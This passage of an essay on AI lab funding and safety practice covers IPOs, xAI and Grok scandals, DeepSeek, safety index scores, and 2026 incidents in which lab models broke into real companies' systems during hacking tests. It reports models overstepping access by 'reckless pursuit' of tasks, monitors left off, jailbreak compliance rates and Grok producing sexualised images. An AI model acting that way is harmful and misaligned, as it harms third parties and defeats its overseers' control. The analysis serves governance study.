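Two weeks later, shares fell again amid war news and reports that a rogue OpenAI model had attacked the United Nations (Dittman, 2026, *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI*). If the incident contributed to the fall, shareholders of other companies bore part of the cost of a private lab's mistake.

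### Anthropic's first weeks on the market

Anthropic still went public two months after Amodei's essay. In September, the company had been considering raising up to $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion (Randall, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*). It raised $81.3 billion from the public at a lower valuation. Slower third-quarter growth could explain the difference as easily as the essay could.

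Anthropic sold the shares at $83 each, and they closed 17% higher on the first day, 19 November 2026. Fortune reported that they fell below $83 within a week and were about 45% above that price by 4 December. Those eleven trading days are far too few to estimate α and β. With swings this large, even a 10% fall after a delayed model might not stand out from ordinary trading.

Share price swings could still affect decisions. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, and like Zhipu it has no other business to steady the price when a rival overtakes it. But the founders hold most of the votes, so shareholders can't easily remove them over a bad month.

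### Do managers act on the share price?

In other industries, listed companies that narrowly met their earnings forecasts had more injuries, which suggests that their managers care about investors' reactions. Altman and Jeff Dean have both said that it is easier to put other things ahead of profit outside a public company. Their statements are useful evidence of how executives think, but both men were explaining decisions that also suited them for other reasons.

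The behaviour of Alphabet and Meta suggests that they can resist pressure from the stock market. Shareholders have objected to AI spending more often and more strongly than to any delayed model, yet Alphabet expects its capital spending to rise by about half in 2027. If its managers can ignore a loss of more than $500 billion in market value in one day, they could surely ignore a smaller fall caused by a few more weeks of testing. Google's founders and Mark Zuckerberg control most of the votes at their companies, so they can act against other shareholders' wishes. Microsoft has no such protection, and neither does a lab that must sell new shares soon.

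There is very little evidence that managers respond to stock market reactions by skipping safety steps. The best candidate is Bard, because Google's responsible innovation chief removed her reviewers' recommendation against release weeks after the $100 billion fall. But Google was already hurrying before investors reacted. Its "code red" dated from December 2022, two months before the fall, and Terada found no significant reaction in Alphabet's share price to ChatGPT's release.

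Google's managers may have expected the share price to fall and hurried a launch to prevent it, as Stein's theory would predict. Share prices can't show this kind of pressure, because if the launch prevents the fall, there is nothing to measure. To find evidence of the pressure, investigators would need internal messages in which managers discussed the share price while deciding how long to test.

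## What changes when one wealthy founder pays?

Funding rounds and compute contracts tend to push a lab to rush. A wealthy founder's money doesn't consistently do so, because the founder can absorb years of losses and postpone a launch, or order a launch that every tester opposes. The lab is therefore only as careful as its founder, and its level of caution can change whenever the founder's aims change.

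Requiring a second person to approve a launch can reduce the share of dangerous models a lab releases. As a rough example with invented numbers, suppose a person who reads a dangerous model's test results has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. A founder who decides alone would launch 20% of the lab's dangerous models. If a second person must also agree, and the two make their mistakes independently, the share falls to 4% (0.2 × 0.2). However, if each of them also wrongly objects to 20% of safe models, the lab would hold back 36% of those (1 − 0.8²) instead of 20%. The benefit shrinks if the founder hires someone who thinks the same way, and disappears if the founder can overrule that person.

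### Musk's money at OpenAI

A founder can also stop paying. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, when its backers announced pledges of $1 billion, but they gave far less. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that Musk had given less than $45 million and other donors more than $90 million.

In 2017 OpenAI's leaders decided they needed much more computing power and began to discuss creating a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. He withheld funding during the talks, and the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs. Musk then suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, and left the board in February 2018.

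OpenAI published this account while Musk was suing it, so it isn't neutral. When Musk left, OpenAI said it was to avoid a conflict with Tesla's AI work, and he argues that OpenAI betrayed the nonprofit he had paid for. But OpenAI also published a December 2018 email in which Musk told its leaders they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Three months later, OpenAI created the subsidiary that could offer investors a limited return.

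Musk had supplied at most about a third of OpenAI's donations, yet that was enough for him to seek control of the organisation. His departure also left OpenAI more dependent on investors, though the rising cost of computing power would probably have led it to raise money from them anyway.

### Who paid for xAI?

Musk set up xAI in March 2023, and outsiders soon supplied much of its money. The table draws on company announcements, company filings and press reports.

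| Date | Event | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | xAI reports raising $135 million | Unnamed investors |
| May 2024 | $6bn round | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, Fidelity and others |
| December 2024 | $6bn round | Earlier backers, BlackRock, Nvidia and others |
| March 2025 | xAI buys X, Musk's social network | Paid in xAI shares |
| July 2025 | $10bn | Half loans, half shares; reportedly $2bn from SpaceX |
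| January 2026 | $20bn round | Fidelity, Qatar's state fund, Nvidia and others; $2bn from Tesla |
| 2 February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI | Paid in SpaceX shares |
| 12 June 2026 | SpaceX goes public | Stock market investors |

xAI therefore stopped being purely founder-funded by May 2024 at the latest. By the same month, CNBC later reported, it had also given up its status as a public benefit corporation. For most of its first three years, it raised money like an independent lab, while Musk controlled it like a founder-funded one. Only between February and June 2026 did a private company under Musk's control pay for it. It still counts as founder-funded because Musk controls SpaceX, but stock market investors now supply part of the money.

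The merger valued xAI at about $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion (The Next Web, 2026). The listing initially raised about $75 billion, according to *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (Ruwitch, 2026). The total later rose to $85 billion, presumably because the banks used their option to buy extra shares.

SpaceX needs that money because its profitable business, the satellite internet service Starlink, earns far less than the company spends on AI. The figures below come from SpaceX's prospectus. Adjusted earnings leave out depreciation and stock-based pay, among other things, and the AI column includes the social network X.

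| | AI | Starlink |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted earnings, 2025 | −$1.2bn | $7.2bn |
| Capital spending, 2025 | $12.7bn | $4.2bn |
| Left over, 2025 | −$14.0bn | $3.0bn |
| Left over, first quarter of 2026 | −$8.3bn | $0.8bn |

Starlink's surplus would have covered about a fifth of the AI shortfall in 2025 and less than a tenth in early 2026. SpaceX is therefore much less able than Alphabet to support an AI business. At the first quarter's rate, $85 billion would cover the whole company's shortfall, including rockets, for a little over two years, not counting interest.

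Anthropic, a rival, now helps to pay by renting computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). That is more than four times what SpaceX's AI business, including X, earned per month in early 2026. According to Ehsan's *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (2026), Musk judges success in AI by revenue per chip, and SpaceX may do best on that measure by helping its rivals. The contract reduces the need to rush Grok, xAI's chatbot, but its short notice period makes the income insecure.

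### What can SpaceX's shareholders do?

SpaceX's new shareholders have almost no way to restrain Musk. He held 85.1% of the votes before the listing, and only holders of a special class of shares can remove him as chairman or chief executive. He owned 93.6% of that class.

Shareholders must own 3% of the shares to sue the directors on the company's behalf, a stake worth $37.5 billion at the merger's combined valuation of $1.25 trillion. At Anthropic, shareholders with $2 million worth of shares can sue over how the directors balance profit against the public benefit.

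SOC Investment Group, an investor in the case, had to settle for writing a letter. The group complained that the SpaceX filing left out a March 2026 post in which Musk said xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after many staff had left, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*.

Musk also faces some financial pressure. About a fifth of his SpaceX shares, some 1.3 billion, vest only if the company meets performance and other conditions. But he decides how much those shares matter to him, and nobody can dismiss him for giving them up.

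### Grok's posts and a late model card

Before the merger, xAI had broken several promises about safety. In May 2025 Grok began telling X users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they asked about something else. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised to prevent employees from changing them without review.

On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts. xAI deleted posts and, four days later, apologised. It said a faulty update had been active for 16 hours and made Grok copy the tone of X users, including extremists. The update contained instructions not to fear offending politically correct people. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Either xAI had skipped the review it promised in May, or the reviewers had approved those instructions.

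Customers barely punished xAI for the posts. Six days later, the Pentagon announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million, the same maximum it offered Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the posts, without a system card. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called its handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. It published the results on 20 August, six weeks late, together with the final version of a safety framework it had promised for May.

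This was a cut corner, but not one unique to founder-funded labs. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks late, and OpenAI published its card for GPT-4o three months late. xAI also improved, publishing a card for Grok 4.1 on the day the model launched in November 2025. xAI still depended on outside investors then, so the merger can't explain the improvement.

Grok 4 also showed how a founder's views can influence a product. Users found that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. xAI said that the model had no opinion of its own and was looking for what the company or Musk might think. xAI changed Grok's instructions to stop this.

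### Sexualised images of real people

A more serious failure followed around the end of December 2025, when X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs and Grok posted the results in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that seemed to show children.

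The company had months of warning. In August 2025, a journalist at The Verge found that Grok's "Spicy" setting produced topless videos of Taylor Swift even though the journalist hadn't asked for nudity. CNN reported in January 2026 that Musk had long been unhappy with restrictions on Grok and had complained at a recent meeting about limits on its image generator. Three members of the company's safety team had left in the weeks before the scandal. The Washington Post reported that the team had two or three people for most of 2025.

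Musk's first public reaction included laughing emojis. He then warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, and said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. On 9 January X limited image generation in public replies to paying users but did not remove the feature. Five days later X said it would stop Grok from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing.

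With nobody inside the company able to overrule Musk, the effective objections came from governments:

- Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026, and British and European regulators opened investigations.
- California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and ordered xAI two days later to stop creating and distributing such images of children, according to Axios' *California orders Musk's xAI to stop allowing fake sexualized images of minors* (2026).
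- A week later, 35 attorneys general asked xAI how it would prevent new images, remove existing ones, act against the users responsible and let people stop Grok from editing their posts, according to the Maryland Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*.
- In February Ireland's data protection authority began a large inquiry.
- Baltimore sued xAI in March, as Stempel (2026) reported in *Baltimore sues Elon Musk's xAI over Grok sexual 'deepfakes'*.
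- On 1 December New Mexico sued xAI, X, SpaceX and Musk personally. The state says the companies ignored years of warnings, including some from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026).

No court has yet tested New Mexico's allegations. If the state proves them, the case will be a clear example of a company releasing a product it knew had a serious defect. The Verge's August article makes it hard to argue that nobody could have expected the problem.

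Because New Mexico is also suing Musk himself, limited liability may not protect his personal fortune this time.

### Did the merger make xAI more careful?

Under Shavell's theory, the merger should have made xAI more careful, because a scandal over Grok can now also hurt a rocket company and a satellite network. SpaceX warned investors that it could lose access to some markets because of the investigations. The Jerusalem Post reported in April that it was unclear whether the warning applied to all of SpaceX or only to xAI.

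The evidence since February is mixed. In its June prospectus, SpaceX still listed "Spicy" and "Unhinged" settings among Grok's features and acknowledged that such settings raised the risk of "nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". In July, xAI sued a user it accused of making child sexual abuse images with Grok (Maruf, *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*). Lawsuits may deter some users, but they don't make the model safer. In September, SpaceX launched Grok 4.7 with safety upgrades, according to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026).

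The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave both xAI and DeepSeek failing grades. It found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and nothing in the company's procedures that tied a dangerous test result to a release decision. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the index does not reflect any later improvements. The institute probably did not start out hostile to Musk, who gave it $10 million in 2015.

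### DeepSeek had little need to sell

DeepSeek is a better test of the effect of a founder's money, because until June 2026 it relied on the profits of Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer. "Money has never been the problem for us," Liang told the Chinese publication 36Kr in 2024. He said the problem was the American restrictions on advanced chips. DeepSeek let anyone download its best models for free and charged very little for running them.

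DeepSeek had little pressure to sell but was not among the most careful labs, which suggests that such pressure is not the main reason labs cut corners. It had plenty of time. In June 2025 The Information reported that Liang was holding back the successor to R1 because he was not satisfied with its performance. Like Google's and Meta's delays, this one was meant to improve the product, not to finish safety tests.

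DeepSeek has never published a safety framework. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The centre belongs to a government that wants American labs to win, but the gap is too large to dismiss. The gap also matters more because anyone can download the model, and DeepSeek can't withdraw those copies or add safeguards to them.

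DeepSeek did include safety tests in the R1 article it published in Nature that same month, eight months after the release. Chinese regulation may explain part of its silence, since a company that leaves safety policy to the state has less reason to write its own. But freedom from investors and customers didn't lead DeepSeek to adopt the precautions its American rivals had taken.

Eventually, Liang's money was not enough. Bloomberg put High-Flyer's assets under management at around $10 billion in early 2026, less than DeepSeek's second outside round of nearly $16 billion. As at OpenAI and xAI, one person's backing lasted only until the lab needed more computing power than that person could or would pay for.

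### Can a founder who fears AI afford to be careful?

The best argument for founder funding is that a rich person who is afraid of AI can put safety ahead of money without having to persuade anyone else. Musk seems an ideal candidate because he has warned about AI since at least 2014 and the listing probably made him a trillionaire.

Elon Musk can certainly afford to delay a model. SpaceX's AI business, which includes X, took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, or about $270 million a month. Losing a whole month of that revenue to a delay would have increased the business's shortfall for that month by only about a tenth.

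His public positions give the argument some support. In August 2024 he backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures from the largest developers, including his own company. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. In 2025 xAI signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI, while Meta refused to sign any of the code. His signature on a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause is weaker evidence, because he had set up xAI less than two weeks earlier and a pause would not have set back a lab without a model.

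Musk's idea of safety also differs from that of most testers. He has argued since founding xAI that the safest AI would seek the truth and be as curious as possible, and that training a model to be politically correct is dangerous because it teaches the model to lie. A person who believes this may remove restrictions for the sake of safety. In February 2026 a former employee told The Verge that to Musk "safety means censorship". So even a founder who sincerely fears AI may neglect the dangers that worry others, and no board or trust at xAI can make him address them.

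In September 2026, Musk backed Amodei's call for slower development (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026). Just over a week later, SpaceX launched Grok 4.7. The two are compatible because Amodei had asked the whole industry to slow down, not one lab to stop. But supporting a general slowdown requires little sacrifice from a company whose owner reportedly thinks it is falling behind. Holding back a finished Grok model for more tests would be much stronger evidence of caution, and Musk could order it without anyone's consent.

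## What do outside safety ratings show about funding and safety?

Outside ratings partly correct for the uneven attention that companies get from journalists and courts, because the raters ask the same questions about every company. The scores can also be averaged by funding model, though only for a handful of companies.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The broadest recent rating is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators, which are specific practices or results, such as whether outsiders may test a model before release. The indicators fall into six domains:

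- risk assessment (6 indicators): tests for dangerous abilities, by the company and by outsiders
- current harms (9): benchmark results, privacy, serious incidents and military use
- safety frameworks (4): how the company identifies and handles risks
- existential safety (4): plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- governance and accountability (4): legal structure and protection for whistleblowers
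- information sharing (10): what the company tells the public and governments

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers and news reports, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Six are academics and one runs a youth campaign group. Each graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute turned the letter grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domains.

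### Sorting the scores by funding

The table also includes scores from the two previous editions, which the Future of Life Institute published in July and December 2025.

| Company | Funding on 3 June 2026 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent, private | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Independent, private | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Big Tech division | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
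| Meta | Big Tech division | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Independent, listed | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | Big Tech division | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | Founder-funded | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Founder-funded | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Independent, private | – | – | 0.33 |

Z.ai (Zhipu) counts as independent because it has no larger parent business. Its shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026. The "founder-funded" label fits the other two labs well at the date of the evidence, because SpaceX had not yet gone public and DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in the month the evidence dates from.

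The three independent labs, Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, have an average safety rating of 1.76, compared with 1.40 for the three Big Tech divisions and 0.56 for the two founder-funded labs. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is 2.33 points, more than six times the independents' 0.36-point lead over Big Tech. That lead also depends heavily on which companies the comparison includes.

| Companies compared | Independent | Big Tech | Independents' lead |
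|---|---|---|---|
| All except Z.ai | 1.76 | 1.40 | 0.36 |
| All, with Z.ai | 1.54 | 1.40 | 0.14 |
| Without Mistral, with Z.ai | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| Without Mistral or Z.ai | 2.47 | 1.40 | 1.07 |
| Without Anthropic, with Z.ai | 1.16 | 1.40 | −0.24 |
| American companies only | 2.47 | 1.67 | 0.80 |
| Chinese companies only | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.01 |

Leaving out Anthropic alone puts Big Tech ahead. Even the original lead of 0.36 is unremarkable, because seven of the ten ways to divide those six companies into two groups of three produce a gap at least that large.

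Home country matters more than funding in these scores. The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap nearly three times as large as the one between independents and Big Tech. Z.ai and Alibaba are funded differently but score almost the same, which the institute attributes largely to the Chinese rules both must follow.

The low scores of the two founder-funded labs are harder to dismiss. xAI scored lowest among the American companies and DeepSeek lowest among the Chinese ones, which would happen by chance only one time in 15. This is still weak evidence, because it involves only two labs and because Mistral scored lower than either without a rich founder funding it.

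Risk assessment is the domain most relevant to skipped tests, since the overall score mixes many things. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ there, Meta got a D+, xAI a D−, and the other four an F. Among the top three, funding made no visible difference to the grade. The same omissions also appeared under both funding models. No company had run a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people cause harm, on the model the experts assessed. The experts also criticised all four leading companies (two independents and two Big Tech divisions) for weakening their pause commitments.

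### When a score changes, did the money change?

Following one company over time avoids many of these problems. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

Meta's score rose by 0.22. A new source of money can't explain the rise, because Meta's advertising business paid for its AI work throughout. Meta had updated its safety framework as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States, and it answered the survey, which it had not done for the previous edition. It would have come fourth even with its old score, because xAI and Z.ai, which had been only slightly ahead of it, both dropped below that score.

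xAI's funding did change, since SpaceX bought it in February 2026, in the middle of the period. Its score fell by 0.52. DeepSeek makes a useful comparison, because its funding did not change before the evidence closed, and its score fell by 0.55. By the difference-in-differences method, the merger's apparent effect is therefore +0.03, or practically nothing. One comparison company is far too few for a proper estimate, but it shows that a score can drop by half a point without any change of funding. xAI had also stopped answering the survey, and its grade for information sharing fell from C to D. The scandal over Grok's sexualised images began before the merger.

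In a third case, Z.ai's score fell by 0.24 after it listed on the stock market, a larger drop than Alibaba's (0.11) but a smaller one than DeepSeek's. These figures provide no evidence that going public made Z.ai more or less careful.

Some of the change in scores comes from changes to the index itself. Between December and July, two of the eight experts on the Future of Life Institute's panel left and one new expert joined. The institute also added indicators for serious incidents and military use. Letter grades can also exaggerate small changes. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C after losing 0.03 points.

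### Do other ratings put the companies in the same order?

Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI rate companies only on what they promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave less credit for what a company said it "may" do than for what it said it "will" do. Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) scored highest, but two small independents, Magic (11%) and Cohere (8%), were among the bottom three. The four independents averaged 21.5%, against 17.2% for the six companies with larger businesses: Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Naver. These averages leave out G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI helped to write.

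Anthropic's first-place score is out of date because it applies to the policy Anthropic had before it weakened its promise to pause in February 2026. The averages also make independent labs look better than they should, because they leave out labs that never published a framework. Stelling and colleagues list six organisations that promised in Seoul to publish one and had not done so. Five of them were independent labs: Mistral, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI and Inflection AI. Counting those five as zero would lower the independents' average to 9.6%, well below Big Tech's. Failing to publish a promised framework is a way of cutting safety corners, and the smaller independent labs did it more often than the famous ones.

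Stanford's *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures openness by scoring 13 companies on whether they disclose 100 pieces of information, from the sources of their training data to the results of their risk tests. Among the companies that also appear in the AI Safety Index, the independents (Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral) no longer have a clear lead. They average 33.0, compared with 32.7 for Google, Meta and Alibaba and 23.0 for xAI and DeepSeek.

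Adding the remaining companies in Stanford's index puts Big Tech's average ahead, 46.4 to 41.8, but only because of IBM. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, for a model that cost about $10 million to build, far less than a frontier model costs. Without IBM, Big Tech's average drops to 34.3.

The type of customer a company serves explains these scores better than its funding does. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses average 68, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers average 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building on a model takes on some of its risks and so asks more questions about it. This supports the argument that paying customers can make a developer more careful, at least about the documents those customers can read.

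Scores also changed a lot at companies whose funding model stayed the same. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 in a year and Mistral from 55 to 18. The questions had become stricter, but Google faced the same ones and lost only six points. The researchers concluded that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives.

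AI Lab Watch (2025), a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, focuses on preparation for extreme risks. Its scores, from July 2025, are the oldest in the comparison. The table shows the companies that appear in at least three of the four ratings.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, out of 4.3 | Stelling and colleagues | Wan and colleagues, out of 100 | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
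| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 46 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 35 | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 41 | 21% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 31 | 5% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 14 | 3% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No framework | 32 | 1% |

Anthropic leads all four ratings, and xAI scores below Meta in all of them. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind each beat the other in two. The ratings are therefore good evidence that Anthropic has better published safety practices than its rivals, but much weaker evidence that independent labs do in general. A rich parent company doesn't guarantee a good score either, since Microsoft got 3% from AI Lab Watch, the same as xAI.

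Meta's ranking depends heavily on what a rater measures. It scores narrowly above Google DeepMind on promises because its framework describes threats in more detail and Google's relies more on optional wording. But Meta trails far behind when raters look at tests and research.

Agreement between the ratings is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they share material. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. If SaferAI's criteria omit something important, the institute's experts may miss it too.

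### What earns a good grade?

All these raters depend heavily on what companies disclose. The five companies that answered the institute's survey in 2026 took the top five places and average 1.83, while the four that didn't answer average 0.58. Answering is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and would add at most 0.07 points to the overall score (4.3 ÷ 10 ÷ 6) if the experts weighted those indicators equally. But the answers also provide evidence for other indicators, so the full benefit is probably larger. Companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to answer, so answering the survey may explain only part of the gap.

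Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score rose by almost ten points after researchers let companies respond to their initial scores. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Anthropic didn't submit one but still scored higher than any other frontier developer in the index, so its lead can't just be a reward for cooperating with raters.

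The ratings rely on what labs disclose, which is a serious problem for any comparison of funding models. If investor pressure mainly leads labs to cut what outsiders can't see, as Stein's theory suggests, raters will miss some of those cuts. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true.

The institute's score is also slightly circular as evidence about funding, because one of its governance indicators is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. In December, the experts gave OpenAI some credit for being a public benefit corporation. Anthropic and OpenAI can earn points for their legal structure alone, which is harder for a division of an ordinary company. With equal weights, this indicator is worth at most 0.18 points, half of the independents' original lead over Big Tech.

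The experts have strong views. One of them, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, called the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with the results. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call, organised by the institute, to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Someone who thinks the danger of extinction is exaggerated would give some of the indicators no weight. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes that the panel's criticism of military use is a judgement about company policy, not evidence that military work makes a model unsafe. The experts' views probably lower everyone's grades more than they favour one funding model, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how far the experts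 disagreed.

Even a perfect rating of safety practices would not measure financial pressure, because a lab can resist strong pressure or neglect safety under very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaders of independent labs care more about safety than leaders of Big Tech divisions, and that this would raise their labs' scores by one point if money didn't matter. If pressure from investors then lowered the independent labs' scores by 0.64 points more than it lowered the Big Tech divisions' scores, the independent labs would still lead by 0.36, the gap in the actual scores. The same gap would appear if both groups cared equally and Big Tech were under more pressure.

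Repeated ratings of the same company could help separate the two explanations. The institute's next edition should be the first to include evidence from after Anthropic's listing and DeepSeek's first outside funding round. But a company's score can move by half a point while its funding stays the same, so the ratings could reveal only a very large effect of funding.

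## How did the two kinds of company respond to the same events?

Companies can be compared by how they respond to the same event within a few weeks, when the technology, the laws and the public mood are roughly the same for all of them. This avoids mistaking a change in the raters' questions for a decline in a company's safety, or judging a lab careless for a practice that was standard in 2023. A rich parent company can't explain any difference between Google's and Meta's responses, since both labs have one. If OpenAI and Google respond alike, their different funding had no visible effect on what they did.

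On three occasions in 2025 and 2026, most of the large developers had to respond to the same problem, proposal or document. Comparing their responses isn't a true experiment, because the companies also differ in their leaders and competitive position.

### Break-ins during safety tests

In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered real companies' systems during tests of the models' hacking abilities.

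OpenAI's case was the first to become public. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI began investigating after a security alert on 19 July and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were responsible.

Two days from alert to disclosure is fast, but Hugging Face was already investigating and OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long. OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. It admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams had seen signs of the problem in late May, about eight weeks before the disclosure. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant those signs were, and the tests resumed a few days later.

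Anthropic disclosed its first incidents on 30 July and had reported four by 9 September. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta followed OpenAI and Anthropic in the first week of August. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems, the Indian Express reported.

Both independent labs therefore disclosed before both Big Tech companies. With only four companies, that would happen by chance one time in six. The order may also partly reflect when each company discovered its own incident.

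The companies' explanations differed more than the dates. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account of the break-in. It also let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate why the models had behaved as they did, and the two published their own report on 26 August. In an assessment published in September, Anthropic blamed both a configuration mistake that had connected its models to the internet and the models' reckless pursuit of their tasks. Meta attributed its incident to a configuration mistake by an outside testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office.

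On this evidence, the independent labs were more open about their own faults. But OpenAI's incident was by far the most serious, and the victim was publishing its own findings, so OpenAI had more to explain and less chance of hiding it.

### Did OpenAI pause training twice?

OpenAI paused parts of its training several times but never stopped all of it. Two of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves through trial and error. Some reports merged the partial pauses and said that OpenAI paused training in July and again in August, which is roughly right.

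| Start | What OpenAI paused | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the July incident | Research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | OpenAI checked and restarted them one by one |
| Between the incident and 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Resumed after two weeks |
| 7 August | Internal work on its next model, Astra, that did not meet new security rules | Much of it was still paused on 18 August |
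| By 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August |

The dates and details come mainly from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which doesn't give a start date for the two-week pause. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also describes it as a pause in some aspects of training.

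The August pause on Astra had a separate cause, since Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's tests showed that the model might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking, at which the company's safety framework requires safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the pause the day after the company concluded that it couldn't rule out that level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading lab had promised to slow work on its own model because of hacking risks. Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos in April, though no rule required it to.

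OpenAI's pause is among the best evidence that an independent lab will accept a delay when its own rules call for one. The company released Astra on 3 September, four weeks after announcing the pause. It said the new security had come at great cost and had delayed its research. Monitoring models for dangerous behaviour also added about 20% to the computing power the monitored work used.

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, mentioned two less flattering explanations: cynics suspected that the labs were trying to cut spending before going public, or that they had run out of computing power. The first is weak for OpenAI, which owes much of its computing bill even if its chips sit idle. The second is harder to rule out, since a lab that pauses research can use the chips to serve customers. But neither explains why OpenAI would rebuild its security and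 spend more on monitoring.

OpenAI also changed who can stop a run. When its monitoring system raises the most serious kind of alert, the staff on duty now have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, even if they aren't sure the alert is real. Most of the refusals discussed so far depend instead on somebody persuading a chief executive or a board.

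OpenAI's conduct before the incident looks much worse. It had monitors that could have caught the activity, but they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI later calculated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported in late September that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins. If that report is accurate, managers overrode the people responsible for safety and cut corners before the incident.

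### California sues

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI's admission about the May warnings could help the state argue this. The case has not yet been decided.

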